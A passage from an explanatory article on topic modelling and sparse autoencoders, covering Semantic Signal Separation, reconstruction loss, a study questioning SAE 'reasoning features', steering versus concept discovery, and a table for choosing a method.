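The first row averages 12 settings that Joh and Yu selected after seeing the scores on the same collections, so it somewhat overstates performance. The lead on newsgroup posts is too large for this selection to explain easily, but the lead on Web of Science is small. Word counts did best on Reuters, although the features were slightly ahead when every category counted equally.

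When topic mixtures and topic descriptions are produced separately, the mixtures may depend on features that the descriptions leave out. Joh and Yu examined features that were strongly linked to a topic but not readable enough to describe it. On Reuters, a keyword-based check classed 71% of these as relating to format, financial-news style or numbers. Omitting them makes the subjects clearer, but if these features help sort the articles, a description that mentions only oil prices or grain exports doesn't fully explain the sorting.

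### Independent axes as a simpler option

Semantic Signal Separation, by Kardos and colleagues, also gives each text several values, because it treats independent axes as topics. It uses independent component analysis, which typically rescales the vectors so that all directions have equal variance, then looks for axes whose values are statistically independent. In the vaccine example, subject and negation vary independently, so two axes are enough to record both, and the rescaling keeps the subject's larger variance from obscuring the negation.

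This method is much simpler than training an autoencoder and labelling thousands of features. But it can't find more axes than the embedding has dimensions, and it assumes that subjects are independent, which they often aren't. In Joh and Yu's comparison, it did better than word-based LDA on newsgroup posts but worse on the other two collections. Scoring each document by its largest topic may put the method at a disadvantage, because both the positive and negative ends of an axis can be meaningful.

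### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce its input exactly, and the missing part can affect the network's predictions. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2024 by replacing the vectors at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

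The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older scale, where 0% is the result of replacing the vectors with zeros. That replacement harms the predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Newer autoencoders still lose a noticeable share of the variance in embeddings. Girrbach and Akata's 2026 text autoencoder reproduced 78.5% of it, and one for images reproduced 87.2%. As with clustering, these percentages don't show how serious the loss is.

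Better reconstruction isn't always an improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features and one active at a time could give every vector its own feature. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly but reveal no structure.

### Features that seem to represent reasoning

Feature descriptions can be wrong in the same way as cluster names. Several studies had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the phrases that come with it.

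They first show why the sparsity penalty could favour phrases. Suppose that reasoning texts share one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise vary in many small ways. The cue lies along one direction with strength 1, and the variation has an average squared size of $b^2$, spread evenly over $n$ other directions. Even with ideal feature directions, the share of this variation that survives the penalty is on average at most

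$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the bound is 48% for 100 directions, 5% for 400 and 0.3% for 900. The cue keeps an activation of 0.9 in every case. This is the same kind of loss as in the negation example, but what is lost here is large and consists of many small parts. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation, since real autoencoders are more complicated.

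The experiments tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into text without reasoning made between 45% and 90% of the features more active, though sometimes only slightly. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% showed a large increase.

For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and rephrased real reasoning so that it would no longer activate the feature. The model classed none of these features as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on the formal style of textbook problems.

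The standard was strict, because a single feature had to respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features or stored in a form that no single direction captures. Their results are evidence against interpreting individual features as representing reasoning, but they don't show that the models lack internal representations of it.

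### Themes or causes

Girrbach and Akata conclude from their derivation that features are themes that make up an embedding, and that single features may be poor tools for controlling a model. Zheng and colleagues, however, use features to steer Gemma and succeed most of the time.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues combined many features into one direction and found that this worked better than using a few. Girrbach and Akata's embeddings are the final output of an encoder, so there are no later layers for a feature to affect. Their derivation covers only how an embedding is composed, so it can't rule out that a network's later layers respond to a feature. Calling a feature a theme doesn't show that later layers ignore it, and only an intervention can determine whether they do in a particular network.

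Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, even if they are less good at acting on known ones. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the language model's original vectors. Peng and colleagues consider this unsurprising because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the vector it came from. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model worked better than steering it with an autoencoder feature.

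Their successful examples start without a list of concepts. Movva and colleagues looked for features that predict which news headlines attract readers, and found more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting did. Such a hypothesis is easy to check without the autoencoder, by labelling the headlines for the concept directly, so an unreliable feature wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. Ma and colleagues similarly recommend treating a feature that separates two kinds of text as a hypothesis to test.

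Peng and colleagues also consider two objections. The first is that acting on known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic, matters more than discovery, so success at discovery does not justify investing more in these tools. They answer that many fields have valuable questions that call for discovery. The second is that the division between discovery and acting on known concepts is too sharp, since some newer work also gets competitive results on known concepts. They largely accept this and claim only that the early failures should not discourage work on discovery.

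For topic models, the argument supports using features to explore a collection of texts. Describing a network still requires interventions, such as the substitution test, and untrained or random controls.

### Choosing a method

| Aim | Suitable method | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sort texts that each have one main subject | k-means or BERTopic | One label per text is enough, and the methods are cheap. |
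| Estimate the shares of ordinary subjects in longer documents | LDA on word counts | On bills and Wikipedia, feature-based LDA found mostly similar topics at greater cost. |
| Find themes in poems, stories or short comments | Feature-based LDA | Its advantage over word lists was largest on these texts. |
| Find a few broad contrasts | Semantic Signal Separation | It is simple, but its axes may not match familiar categories. |
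| Explore a collection with descriptions that others can check | MonoTM | Each feature has a readability score, but the analyst should also inspect the features it leaves out. |
| Detect a property known in advance | A classifier on the original vectors | It avoids the reconstruction error. |
| Describe what a network computes | A sparse autoencoder on that network's internal vectors | The features are hypotheses until interventions confirm them. |
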